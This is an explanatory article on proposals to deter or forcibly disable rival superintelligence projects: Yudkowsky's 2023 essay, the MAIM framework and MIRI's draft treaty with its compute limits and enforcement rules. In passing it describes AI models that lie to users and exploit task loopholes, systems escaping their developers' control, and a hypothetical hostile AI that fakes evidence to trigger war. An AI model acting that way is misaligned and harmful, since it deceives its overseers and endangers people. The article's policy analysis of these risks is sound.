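# Proposals to disable rival superintelligence projects by force, and how they were received

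## What such a declaration says and the ideas behind it

Since 2023, several writers on AI and security have proposed that states declare certain AI projects intolerable and stand ready to disable them. The proposed methods range from cyberattack and covert sabotage to airstrikes on data centers, the warehouse-sized buildings full of computer chips where companies train and run AI systems. Some of these writers want to stop superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Others want to stop development earlier, at artificial general intelligence (AGI), which performs at human level across a wide variety of tasks.

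In March 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky published the best-known early version of the proposal in a TIME essay, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with extinction risk from AI, called for a worldwide halt to large training runs and a willingness to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. Two years later Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. They described a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which any state that bids for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt.

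The most recent version comes from Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration national security official now at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), he recommends that the US government run an exercise to test when and how it might stop China from developing AGI. The recommendation is milder than some of the headlines it drew, but the options extend to military strikes on Chinese data centers, according to Wilkins's *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (2026).

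Anyone drafting such a declaration has to answer five questions:

- Who declares it: one state, an alliance, or the parties to a treaty?
- What triggers it, and could an outsider tell that the trigger had come?
- What response do the declaring states threaten?
- Whom does it bind, and does that include the states that declare it?
- What does the target get for complying?

A threat works only if the target expects to be better off obeying. A government has little reason to stop building its own AI if it expects to be attacked anyway, or if it expects to be dominated by a rival's AI once it stops.

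| | 2023 call | 2025 framework | 2026 US planning proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who declares it? | Allied states, through an international agreement | Each AI power, toward its rivals | The United States alone |
| What triggers it? | Training hardware or runs above an agreed ceiling | A bid for AI dominance, above all fully automated AI research | China nearing AGI, or reaching it first |
| What response? | Airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war | Sabotage, from covert cyberattack to strikes on data centers | Options to study, from diplomacy and espionage to cyberattack and strikes |
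| Whom does it bind? | Everyone, including the signatories' own militaries | Every state able to make such a bid | China |
| What does the target get? | The safety of a halt that binds everyone else too | Freedom to build AI short of that line, with rivals under the same threat | Talks, but no stated reward |

The three proposals differ somewhat in kind. Yudkowsky wants governments to adopt a new policy. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang offer MAIM partly as a description of the relationship that already exists between AI powers, whether or not anyone announces it. Stokes proposes planning, which can be done in secret. A secret plan may be useful in a crisis, but it deters nobody.

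### The premise they share

All three proposals are based on the idea that a state that builds a sufficiently advanced AI endangers everyone else, because it might use the AI to dominate its rivals or fail to control it.

The fear of domination centers on what strategists call a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that even nuclear-armed rivals could not effectively resist the state that holds it. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney reconstructs the 2025 framework as starting from the claim that great powers will fear for their security and survival if a rival builds superintelligence alone, and so will use force to prevent it. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, a US research organization, describes what the advantage might consist of in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and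 colleagues. He lists four kinds of power that enthusiasts have attributed to AGI: offensive weapons, including cyberweapons, against which other states cannot protect themselves; defenses that would stop even a large nuclear attack; explosive economic growth; and tools for manipulating an adversary's politics. A state with the first two could, in principle, ignore its rivals' nuclear arsenals.

AGI might not deliver any of this. In the same volume by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon, a political scientist who studies war, argues that it would not free any state from the danger of nuclear retaliation. That would take either a first strike that destroyed every enemy weapon or a near-perfect defense. The state could not test either one under real conditions, and the other side would have cheap countermeasures, such as decoys, randomized movements, computers cut off from any network and alternative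 means of delivering a bomb. Fearon concludes that AGI would give its owner only limited leverage over a country like the United States or China. Stokes also cautions that a state that built AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence, and CNAS lists ways that effort could fall short.

These doubts weaken the case for striking, but someone may still strike. Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe about AGI. A government convinced that its rival is months from an unbeatable weapon may attack even if no such weapon is possible. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) therefore attribute the race to the expectation of an "overwhelming and enduring first-mover advantage," and treat that expectation as itself a risk to the United States.

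The other fear is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they can no longer stop it. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) of MIRI regard this as the default result of building superintelligence soon, and think it would probably end in human extinction. Yudkowsky's essay in TIME centers on the same fear. In most fields people can learn from their failures and try again, but he expects that a failure with superintelligence would leave nobody alive to do so.

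The two fears lead to different rules. If the worry is loss of control, it doesn't matter which country builds the system, because an American system that escapes its makers is as dangerous to Americans as a Chinese one. That is why the 2023 call binds the states that sign it, including their militaries. If the worry is domination, a government's own project seems like part of the solution, and only its rival's needs to be stopped. The 2026 planning proposals lean this way, although Stokes counts large-scale loss of control among five ways AGI could shift the balance of power. The 2025 framework draws on both fears by defining a project as "destabilizing" if rivals believe it could either give its owner dominance over them or escape human control.

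Stokes and Mueller also define AGI differently. Stokes uses the term for human-level performance across many tasks, while Mueller also requires that the system be able to improve itself and create new applications autonomously. A red line, meaning a stated threshold whose crossing is supposed to bring a response, would fall in quite different places under these two definitions.

### Why data centers look like targets

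Although software is hard to bomb, the proposals treat AI development as something an outsider could physically interrupt, because it depends on hardware. Training a leading model takes many thousands of advanced chips working together, and only a limited number of sites can hold and power them. Such a site costs billions of dollars, so its owner cannot easily build a spare. It is also large enough to show up in satellite images, along with its substations and cooling plant.

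A data center is also easier to disable than to destroy. Its chips turn nearly all the electricity they draw into heat, so they must shut down if they lose either power or cooling. An attacker could therefore stop the work without touching the chips, by damaging the transformers that feed the building or the pumps that cool it. Large transformers can take more than a year to replace.

Iran has since shown that the physical part is feasible. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing arm. Two of the three "availability zones" in one AWS region went offline. Availability zones are separate clusters of buildings, designed so that one can fail without taking down the others. The strikes caused structural damage and disrupted the power supply, according to Tom's Hardware's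 *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Observers believe this was the first deliberate air attack on data centers in a conflict, according to Fortune's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026).

The episode is limited evidence about attacks on rival AGI projects. Iran struck commercial cloud facilities during a war that had already begun, and an Iranian news agency tied the attack on Bahrain to the centers' support for enemy military and intelligence work. Nobody was trying to slow a rival's progress toward AGI, and the host countries had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

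The hardware may not stay this exposed, either. Barnett and Scher think outsiders can probably observe and sabotage AI projects fairly well today, because training a model currently takes many thousands of chips. If developers learn to do the same work with fewer chips, or spread it over many sites, the targets will become smaller and more numerous. The speaker in *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, says that a nuclear weapons program needs enrichment plants and leaves radiological traces, whereas AGI needs computing power, electricity and expertise, which already exist together in dozens of facilities around the world.

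Seeing a data center also reveals little about the work inside it. The same chips can train a frontier model or serve ordinary customers, and Mueller expects outsiders to have trouble tracking progress toward AGI precisely. Even an accurate strike would leave much of a project intact, because the engineers would keep their knowledge and might have copies of the trained model elsewhere. Partly for this reason, Mueller's list of what a state might attack extends well beyond data centers to laboratories, chip factories, power stations and transmission lines, the models themselves, and the people who build or finance them.

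### Deterrence, prevention and preemption

Deterring someone means persuading them not to act, and strategists distinguish two main ways of doing it. Deterrence by denial makes the act unlikely to succeed, as when a good safe discourages a burglar who doubts he can open it. Deterrence by punishment threatens a penalty afterward, as when the prospect of prison discourages a burglar who could open the safe easily.

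Both sides can try to deter the other by denial or by punishment. A state that threatens to sabotage a rival's AI project is mainly attempting denial, because it wants the rival to expect to spend billions and still not get the system. The rival may in turn want to deter the sabotage. It can use denial, for instance by hiding or hardening its facilities, shooting down incoming missiles or duplicating the work at a second site. It can also threaten punishment, for instance by promising to attack the saboteur's data centers if its own are attacked.

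In a chapter of Kreps and colleagues, Mueller examines this defending side and identifies a weakness in each method. Denial depends on attacks using up resources. If a cyberattack takes almost none, an adversary may keep trying even at very poor odds. Defenders also have to invest in advance and protect many weak points, while the attacker needs only one. Punishment requires the victim to know who attacked. A missile strike leaves little doubt, but a corrupted file or an unexplained fire may never be traced to a culprit.

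The most familiar case of deterrence by punishment is mutual assured destruction, in which each of two nuclear powers can destroy the other even after absorbing a surprise attack. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) credits this arrangement with a central part in keeping the United States and the Soviet Union out of total war. Even if the Soviet Union had destroyed every American base on the first day, for example, American missile submarines hidden at sea could still have fired back, so an attack made no sense. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang adapted the name for MAIM, but they describe a threat to sabotage a project before it has harmed anyone, whereas nuclear retaliation would fall on a whole society after it had attacked.

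That difference in timing makes the sabotage preventive. A preventive attack is meant to stop a threat that may arise later. In 1981, for example, Israeli aircraft bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor before it had begun operating, to keep Iraq from someday building a bomb. A preemptive attack is meant to strike first against an enemy who appears about to attack. The usual example is Israel's destruction of Egypt's air force on the ground in June 1967, when Egyptian troops were massed near the border, although historians still argue about whether Egypt was going to attack. Lawyers treat the two very differently. Most of the action discussed here is preventive, because a rival that is training a model has not attacked anyone and may never do so. But someone who expects to lose control of a system as soon as its training succeeds might call the danger imminent, which makes the line between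 the two kinds of attack hard to draw.

The idea behind such a declaration predates AI. Between 1945 and 1948, while the United States alone had the atomic bomb, the philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested several times that the West use its monopoly to press the Soviet Union into accepting international control of atomic weapons, with war as the threat behind the demand. Scholars disagree about whether he was advocating preventive war or recommending a threat that he expected Moscow to give in to, and Russell's own later accounts conflict. In the early 1960s US officials faced the question in practice, because China was close to a bomb. The Kennedy and Johnson administrations studied airstrikes and covert sabotage against Chinese nuclear sites, and in 1963 Kennedy had his envoy Averell Harriman sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who showed no interest in helping. In September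 1964 Johnson and his senior advisers decided against an unprovoked strike. China tested its first nuclear weapon the following month.

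## The 2023 call to strike rogue data centers and the treaties drafted since

In late March 2023, Business Insider counted 1,125 signatures on an open letter that asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak had signed it, but Yudkowsky had not. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, which TIME published on March 29, he called a six-month pause better than nothing and expressed respect for those who signed, but he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little.

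### The argument of the essay

The essay's whole argument depends on the premise that if anyone builds a superhuman AI under anything like present conditions, everyone on Earth will die. Yudkowsky considered this the expected outcome, not a remote possibility. More than sixty years passed between the first proposals for artificial intelligence and the systems of 2023. He thought that learning to make a superhuman system safe could easily take thirty years, so a six-month pause would do very little.

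Two and a half years later, MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) gave the reasoning behind the premise in more detail in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They explain that engineers shape an AI's behavior through an automated training process rather than writing it line by line. The process adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers, called weights, until the system performs well. Nobody can read those numbers well enough to tell what goals the system has acquired, or edit them to give it different ones. Developers still cannot reliably stop their models from lying to users or exploiting loopholes in the tasks they set, and those problems are much easier than controlling a system that is smarter than its makers. Such a system might kill people deliberately, to keep them from building a competitor, or as a side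 effect of pursuing an unrelated goal.

If this is right, a policy that leaves even one large project running will fail. Yudkowsky's measures make most sense as a series of attempts to close loopholes. He began with an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs and the closure of the large clusters of GPUs, the chips on which companies train AI. A fixed limit on training would not work for long, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. He therefore wanted governments to cap the computing power that anyone may use to train a system, and to lower the cap over the years.

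The halt would bind governments and militaries too, partly to show China that the United States was not using it to get ahead. He briefly considered an exception for AIs that only solve problems in biology and never learn from internet text, but he would have dropped it at once if it complicated matters.

Laboratories could still move abroad, so governments would need to reach agreements with one another immediately and track every GPU sold. If a country refused to join and built a cluster anyway, Yudkowsky wrote, the countries in the agreement should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the halt, and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." He also wrote that governments should say explicitly in their diplomacy that they rank preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange. Nuclear-armed allies should accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" if that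 is what it takes to make large training runs less likely.

That ranking follows from Yudkowsky's premise that a superhuman AI would kill everyone. A nuclear war could kill billions of people but would probably leave survivors. Exempting nuclear-armed countries would also defeat the purpose of the halt, because the largest nuclear powers are among the countries best able to build such an AI.

Whether a strike is justified depends heavily on what one believes about AI. Suppose, for illustration, that striking a data center carries a 10 percent chance of a nuclear war that kills half of humanity, an expected loss of 5 percent of everyone alive. If the project there has a 99 percent chance of killing everyone, and the strike removes that danger, striking is clearly the lesser evil. But if the danger is only 20 percent, and the strike merely delays the project until it resumes elsewhere, lowering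 the danger to 16 percent, then the strike saves an expected 4 percent of humanity and loses an expected 5 percent. Someone could therefore agree that AI is very dangerous but reject the strike because they doubt it would remove much of the danger. Someone who also counts the future generations that extinction would prevent might still favor it.

### Nuclear weapons, lawful force and private violence

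The sentence about nuclear exchange caused most of the controversy. According to VICE's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*, Yudkowsky wanted the world to "threaten to nuke countries that won't stop researching the new technology." He denied this on Twitter, saying that he had proposed conventional strikes and wanted governments to accept the risk that the target would retaliate with nuclear weapons. He still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first, even to stop a data center. He described the policy as a horrible last resort that he had spent twenty years trying to make unnecessary and did not expect any government to adopt.

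Yudkowsky stated the threat bluntly partly so that other countries wouldn't misjudge it. Suppose, he wrote, that Britain, the United States and China come to believe that a large training run could annihilate their populations, and Russia starts building the cluster to do it. The three might bomb it even if they were certain that Russia would answer with nuclear weapons. If Russia assumed that its arsenal would deter them, it might build the cluster anyway and start a war that neither side wanted. He thought that uncertainty about when countries would fight had helped cause both world wars. His argument for clarity applies even if the three governments are wrong about AI, as long as they believe in the danger and are ready to act on that belief.

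Other critics accused him of calling for violence. Yudkowsky answered that every law rests on force in the end, since someone who defies it goes to jail and may get shot while escaping. He said an honest advocate of a treaty should admit the same about treaties. He distinguished this from violence in the ordinary sense, meaning private individuals initiating force. He had rejected such violence on Twitter in February 2023, weeks before the essay appeared. At the same time, he said that he would in principle support police action or even military force to shut down laboratories that make pathogens more dangerous, under an international ban on that research.

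That answer shows that Yudkowsky plainly opposed private attacks and was not inciting them, but it doesn't settle whether the strike itself would be lawful. He conceded that most international agreements bind only the countries that sign them, and that an alliance announcing its intent to strike a country outside it would be doing something extraordinary.

### How readers received it

Within days, a reporter raised the essay at a White House press briefing. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who shares much of Yudkowsky's worry, compared the official answer to a scene from *Don't Look Up*, a film in which politicians dismiss a warning that a comet will hit the Earth.

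In much of the public argument, people conflated three questions: whether the danger is real, whether the policy would reduce it, and whether Yudkowsky should have said any of this in a mass-market magazine.

On the danger of AI, VICE borrowed the researcher Timnit Gebru's phrase "stochastic parrots" and argued that AI systems had essentially no independent mind. It pointed instead to harms AI was already doing, such as facial recognition errors that had put innocent Black people in jail, and to nuclear weapons, which already exist and whose effects people have seen. The "stochastic parrots" description had become dated by late 2025, when Scher and colleagues could cite models that completed long software tasks on their own and misbehaved both in the laboratory and in use. This evidence shows that AI systems can pursue goals over long stretches of work, but it is far from showing that a more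 capable system would kill everyone.

Many critics who took the danger seriously still thought Yudkowsky was far too sure of it. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site used by many people who work on AI risk, granted that the proposal made sense for someone who put the chance of doom above 99 percent. The commenter's own estimate was under 20 percent, and at that level they considered the proposal "absolutely insane." Mowshowitz called it the only sane proposal for a person with Yudkowsky's beliefs, and he also wanted global limits on training. But he thought humanity had other ways to survive, so he would accept less risk of war to get those limits than Yudkowsky would.

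VICE objected to the policy on the grounds that an American or Chinese airstrike on the other's territory would start a war. The United States had recently shot down a Chinese balloon over its territory, and VICE found it hard to imagine a milder response to the bombing of a data center in San Antonio.

A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum made a fuller case by reversing the roles in a scenario where Xi Jinping decides AI is an imminent threat to humanity and gives the United States six months to dismantle OpenAI before China bombs Silicon Valley. The critic put the chance of American compliance below 1 percent, because the United States would suspect a bluff and expect that giving in would invite more ultimatums from China and everyone else. It might even speed up its AI work in the hope of developing a defense, and move its data centers somewhere safer. The critic expected the same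 result whenever a nuclear-armed country refused to join a treaty.

The same critic had other objections that don't depend on the bluff. A world alarmed enough to risk nuclear war over AI would have better options than bombing, because it would also be willing to spend trillions of dollars on making AI safe and to cut off a country outside the treaty from chips and the internet. It would be wrong to bomb a small country such as Uganda for training a medical AI in breach of a treaty it never signed. A hostile AI could also exploit the policy by planting false evidence that a nuclear-armed state was hiding a cluster, so that governments that feared AI would start a war with that state.

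Defenders replied that Yudkowsky was only describing how states would enforce a treaty, and that diplomacy and sanctions would come first. Some cited Israel's strikes on Osirak and, in 2007, on a suspected Syrian reactor, neither of which led to a full-scale war. Others on the forum pointed out that neither target had nuclear weapons, and that states back most treaties by threatening sanctions or threatening to stop complying themselves, and seldom by bombing. The defenders were right that an airstrike after a long series of warnings is different from a sudden ultimatum, but the essay goes straight from evidence of a cluster to the airstrike, and its readers added the steps in between.

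Opinion on whether the essay should have made its call publicly was more mixed than the angriest posts suggest. Mowshowitz complained that the loudest critics had misrepresented a willingness to enforce an agreement as a demand for immediate bombing, and had then used that version to dismiss any argument about extinction. Still, he would have left out the two most quoted sentences. The technology commentator Mike Solana accused people worried about AI of being about to get someone killed, and also of not believing their own claims, since true believers would already have turned violent. On the forum, some expected the whole field to lose credibility with people who wanted to use AI to improve the world. Others thought that an extreme demand might make moderate ones look more reasonable. One forum user showed the essay to four friends outside the field. The first found it hard to see why an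 AI would want to kill everyone but favored slowing down anyway, and the second agreed that safeguards were needed but found the essay overwrought.

### From the essay to treaty text

The essay left open how low the ceiling should be, who would watch the chips and who would decide on a strike. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (November 2023) was an early attempt at legal language. It borrowed from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, and noted that few people had tried to write anything concrete despite wide interest in international rules for AI.

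In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, restated the premise in a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its online supplement includes MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. MIRI offered the draft in response to members of the US House and Senate, among others, who had asked what specific legislation would help, but admitted that its writers were not policy experts. The enforcement clause, *Article XII*, would give airstrikes a legal basis by allowing members to take "Protective Actions" against any state building toward superintelligence, up to and including "military actions to disable or destroy AI hardware."

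Two months later Scher and colleagues published a revised version, which they call an agreement instead of a treaty. They kept the clause on force almost word for word. The earlier draft had given most of the monitoring to a powerful new international authority, but the revision leaves much of it to American and Chinese intelligence agencies, with an international technical body to coordinate them and collect what they find. The revision also drops a requirement that the governing council report to all the members after reviewing each use of force.

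The revised case relies on a lower probability of extinction than the essay's. Scher and colleagues share Yudkowsky's view of where AI is heading, but they argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify a halt, since regulators of nuclear power and other industries already require strict measures against far smaller risks. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38 percent of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 percent chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. The lower figure makes a halt easier to defend, but going by the invented numbers above, it gives less support to a strike that risks nuclear war.

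### What the agreement would limit and how it would be monitored

The draft sets three limits on training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs. It also requires members to move any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips into monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would exempt home computers but cover a cluster at a well-funded university laboratory. The last column of the table shows how long a run of each size would take on the largest unmonitored cluster allowed, if the chips worked at half their top speed.

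| Size of training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10²² FLOP | The developer must report the run and get written approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site | About two weeks |
| Above 10²³ FLOP | Nobody may do this much further training on an existing model | About five months |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Nobody may do any training on this scale | About four years |

A violator with one small cluster would therefore need years to train a large new model, but could substantially retrain an existing one in less than half a year. Linking several small clusters would speed this up, which is one reason the draft also restricts research on distributed training.

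Many existing models exceed these limits. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the top limit. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), about 30 models had been trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as of 2025, starting with GPT-4. Scher and colleagues set the limits low on purpose because nobody knows what scale of training would produce a dangerous system.

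Yudkowsky had wanted the ceiling to fall over time because algorithms improve. The drafters estimate that these improvements cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year. After three years, a model that once took 10²⁴ FLOP would take less than 4 × 10²². To enforce a falling ceiling, monitors would have to watch ever smaller clusters and eventually home computers, which the drafters consider both impractical and wrong. A single discovery can also bring years of such gains at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the required computation about sevenfold.

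The draft treaty would restrict the research itself, which the 2023 essay had not proposed. Members would ban work that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, but allow narrower work on things like medical diagnosis or self-driving cars. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could tighten the limits immediately for up to thirty days before the governing council had to approve the change. The draft is gentler than the essay on large clusters, which Yudkowsky wanted shut down, because it would let them keep running existing models under supervision.

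Monitoring starts with the chips because so few companies can make them. As MIRI describes the supply chain, American firms, mainly Nvidia, design most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of them, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print their finest features. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory onward, and intelligence agencies and police would look for those already in circulation. Research is harder to monitor. The drafters rely on the number of important researchers being small, perhaps 5,000 on the technical staff of the top companies, and propose interviews, auditors inside high-risk organizations, and asylum for whistleblowers.

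The draft treaty would allow challenge inspections of suspicious sites, modeled on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, with access due within 24 hours. But each inspection would need unanimous approval from an Executive Council initially made up of only the United States and China, so either country could veto an inspection of its own facilities. To compensate, the draft would have each country gather its own intelligence on the other. That may be realistic, since neither would trust an international body to do it. But when one of them accused the other of a violation, which is the most important case, the evidence might come entirely from the accuser.

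### Action against violators and outsiders

In a dispute between members, the accused government would first receive a question, which it would have 36 hours to acknowledge and five days to answer. If the answer did not satisfy the accuser, the council could investigate. If the council found a violation, it could impose more monitoring, demand that the violator give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend Protective Actions.

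Members could also take Protective Actions on their own, without waiting for the council, against fellow members or non-members. They would need "credible evidence" that the target was working toward superintelligence or was about to start. Under the draft, members are to assume that developers who break the compute and research limits without authorization are trying to build superintelligence, so such a breach is in effect the trigger. An outsider can check for a breach more easily than for an intention, but a breach is weaker evidence that a catastrophe is near.

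A member would normally have to try measures such as trade restrictions or economic sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans, and an appeal to the UN Security Council before turning to cyberattacks, the seizure of chips, or military strikes on hardware and facilities. The draft waives this order in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations." That exception could apply in many cases, because a government that feared superintelligence enough to consider an airstrike would probably also believe it had little time.

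Other conditions limit the force itself. The attacker would have to:

- keep harm to civilians and essential services as low as practical;
- state publicly what it was targeting, why, and what would make it stop;
- stop once the dangerous work had ended;
- refrain from using the operation to change a regime, seize resources or annex territory.

Other members would promise not to retaliate. The council would review each action afterward to decide whether it was necessary and proportionate. But according to MIRI, the council would make its governance decisions unanimously. If that rule covers these reviews, the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

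Scher and colleagues recognize that they could have left all of this unsaid, as many arms control agreements do. They spell it out because they think that the prospect of force would hold the agreement together and that explicit conditions make abuse harder. Yudkowsky gave much the same reason for being blunt in 2023. The drafters added steps to take before a strike, limits on the strike and a review after it. Their enforcement clause also drops his most controversial line and doesn't mention nuclear-armed targets or how much risk of nuclear war to accept. But the clause makes no exception for nuclear powers, so that risk remains.

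Under the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, a member could withdraw on twelve months' notice but would have to spend that year giving up or permanently disabling its large chip clusters. Members could still act against it if it later worked toward superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that withdrawal would be hard to police, citing North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

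Members might seldom have to use these measures. MIRI expects most countries to join, because members would share the use of supervised computing clusters and richer countries would cover much of the early cost of monitoring. Countries that stayed out would lose access to advanced chips and could not sell AI services to members. They would become less able to train a dangerous system as their existing chips wore out and became obsolete.

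MIRI is less confident about deterring outsiders who see superintelligence as a prize. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the agreement to a wartime alliance such as the one between Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union, and argues that some powerful actors may want superintelligence too much for any threat to deter them. The coalition would then have to defeat their projects by making it impossible for anyone to build superintelligence unsafely, and its members would have to carry out some of the operations that the agreement describes.

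This is in tension with an earlier MIRI assessment, in which Barnett and Scher compared four possible futures and rated the risk of war as low under an internationally agreed halt and high if rivals hold each other back by threatening sabotage. The difference is plausible if nearly everyone joins the halt willingly. But if a nuclear-armed country stays out and continues development, members of the agreement would face much the same choice as rivals in the sabotage scenario.

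### How reviewers received the drafts

Reviewers have mostly questioned whether a halt is achievable and have said less about the details of the enforcement clause. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) breaks the case in Yudkowsky and Soares's book into separate claims. It concludes that the book defends the claim that superintelligence is dangerous much more fully than two others the policy needs: that a treaty is the best way to avert the catastrophe, and that governments must adopt it now. This gap matters for enforcement because a strike is justified only if the agreement it protects is a good idea.

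*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) asks whether outsiders could verify a moratorium and, if so, whether states would accept the necessary monitoring. Plans for international control of atomic energy have faced similar obstacles since the 1940s. The paper suggests that channeling AI development may be more feasible than restricting AI capabilities.

Some readers who accept the danger object instead that the draft lacks a plan for ending the halt. Scher and colleagues list possible conditions for ending it, including a field of safety research with years of demonstrated success and broad agreement that its methods work, but they leave the details open and expect the halt might last for decades. Members would also have to stay willing to use force throughout a long halt, under governments that nobody can predict.

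The most hopeful response to these doubts is that governments might come to want the halt for selfish reasons. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a game-theoretic paper from May 2026, challenges the assumption that a pause must go against a country's interests by identifying conditions under which a moratorium, rather than racing, becomes a state's best choice. It also cites polling in which 64 percent of Americans thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, likewise argues that no country has an interest in building an AI that could wipe out humanity. Governments that agree have less need to threaten one another, so the threat of force is for those that disagree or think they can win the race safely.

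### A coalition without the superpowers

MIRI's draft depends on the United States and China agreeing to lead it. Scher and colleagues admit that as of mid-2025 neither was worried enough to do so. Another 2025 proposal therefore starts with the middle powers, countries that have economic weight but cannot compete in the race themselves. Its drafters argue that these countries face a "Vassal's Wager," in which they can ally themselves with a superpower and hope that it keeps its AI under control and still respects its allies' independence once it has a decisive strategic advantage.

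The middle powers would instead form a coalition to stop anyone, including the superpowers, from building superintelligence. The agreement would take effect once its members accounted for at least 20 percent of the world's economic output and 20 percent of its population. Until then, countries could declare their willingness to join without provoking a superpower or taking on the full burden of membership. The population requirement is harder to meet, because the European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia together have less than a tenth of the world's people. The coalition would also need India or several other large developing countries.

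Coalition members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software and limit imports of AI services from outsiders. If a country crossed one of their published red lines for AI research, the members would jointly tighten export controls, then impose targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, and finally complete economic isolation. Acting together would spread any retaliation among them, and publishing the penalties in advance would let a superpower know where the lines were. In extreme cases, members would treat the most dangerous research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defense.

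In this proposal, force comes after a much longer economic campaign than in Yudkowsky's 2023 essay. The essay imagined nuclear-armed allies disabling a cluster in a country that refused to join, whereas here a group made up mostly of countries without nuclear weapons would threaten the United States or China. A related proposal, addressed to France, Britain and the European Union, would start with a smaller coalition open to anyone who wanted to join, and would keep its thresholds for action somewhat ambiguous. Yudkowsky disagrees with that approach, because he thinks ambiguity about when countries will fight is what gets them into wars.

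Economic pressure may come too late in either version. One commenter on the middle-power proposal objected that if American or Chinese leaders believed superintelligence was two to five years away, they would accept enormous economic losses for a chance at decisive advantage. The commenter also expected Washington to draw members away one at a time by offering each reasons to leave early. A defender of the plan suggested heavy penalties for leaving, but conceded that it would work only if members' leaders were deeply convinced of the danger, including the danger of one superpower permanently dominating the world. The defender also thought sanctions might at least slow the superpowers down while the middle powers became more serious about military deterrence.

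Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives these countries nearly the opposite advice. It expects American companies to develop superintelligence, probably on American soil, and argues that the United States needs the middle powers' help to beat China. It thinks their best chance is to provide that help and bargain for a share of the benefits. A government cannot easily follow both strategies, because helping would speed up the project that the coalition means to stop.

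## Mutual Assured AI Malfunction: the 2025 deterrence framework

The treaty drafters want governments to agree on a limit first and enforce it afterward. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect the great powers to keep competing and distrusting one another, so they look for a way to restrain a dangerous project without an agreement. They think one already exists, because each of these powers can wreck the others' AI projects, and a government that knows this has little to gain from an open bid for dominance.

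Deterrence through MAIM is one of three parts of the strategy, and it applies only to states powerful enough to threaten one another's projects. The second part, nonproliferation, would keep advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, whom governments cannot reliably deter. Under the third, competitiveness, states would strengthen their economies and armed forces with AI, for example by making more of their own chips.

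### Three strategies the authors reject

One option Hendrycks and colleagues consider is to leave AI developers alone. Supporters oppose both mandatory tests for dangerous capabilities and export controls on chips, and they want American companies to keep publishing the weights of advanced models so that anyone can run them. Hendrycks and colleagues object that terrorists could run them too, and that AI may soon match expert hackers and virologists.

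Another option is a voluntary moratorium, in which the major powers stop AI development either immediately or once tests reveal a hazardous capability, such as hacking. But militaries want exactly these capabilities. Even if the United States and China signed a treaty, each would fear that the other was continuing in secret, and would continue too. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls such a treaty toothless. Nobody could catch a violator without a way to check what laboratories are doing, and a violator who was caught would have little reason to stop unless other countries were ready to use force.

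That is a good objection to the 2023 open letter, which asked laboratories to pause voluntarily for six months. It applies less to Yudkowsky's call, which also assumes that a halt needs force behind it, or to MIRI's draft agreement, which adds inspections.

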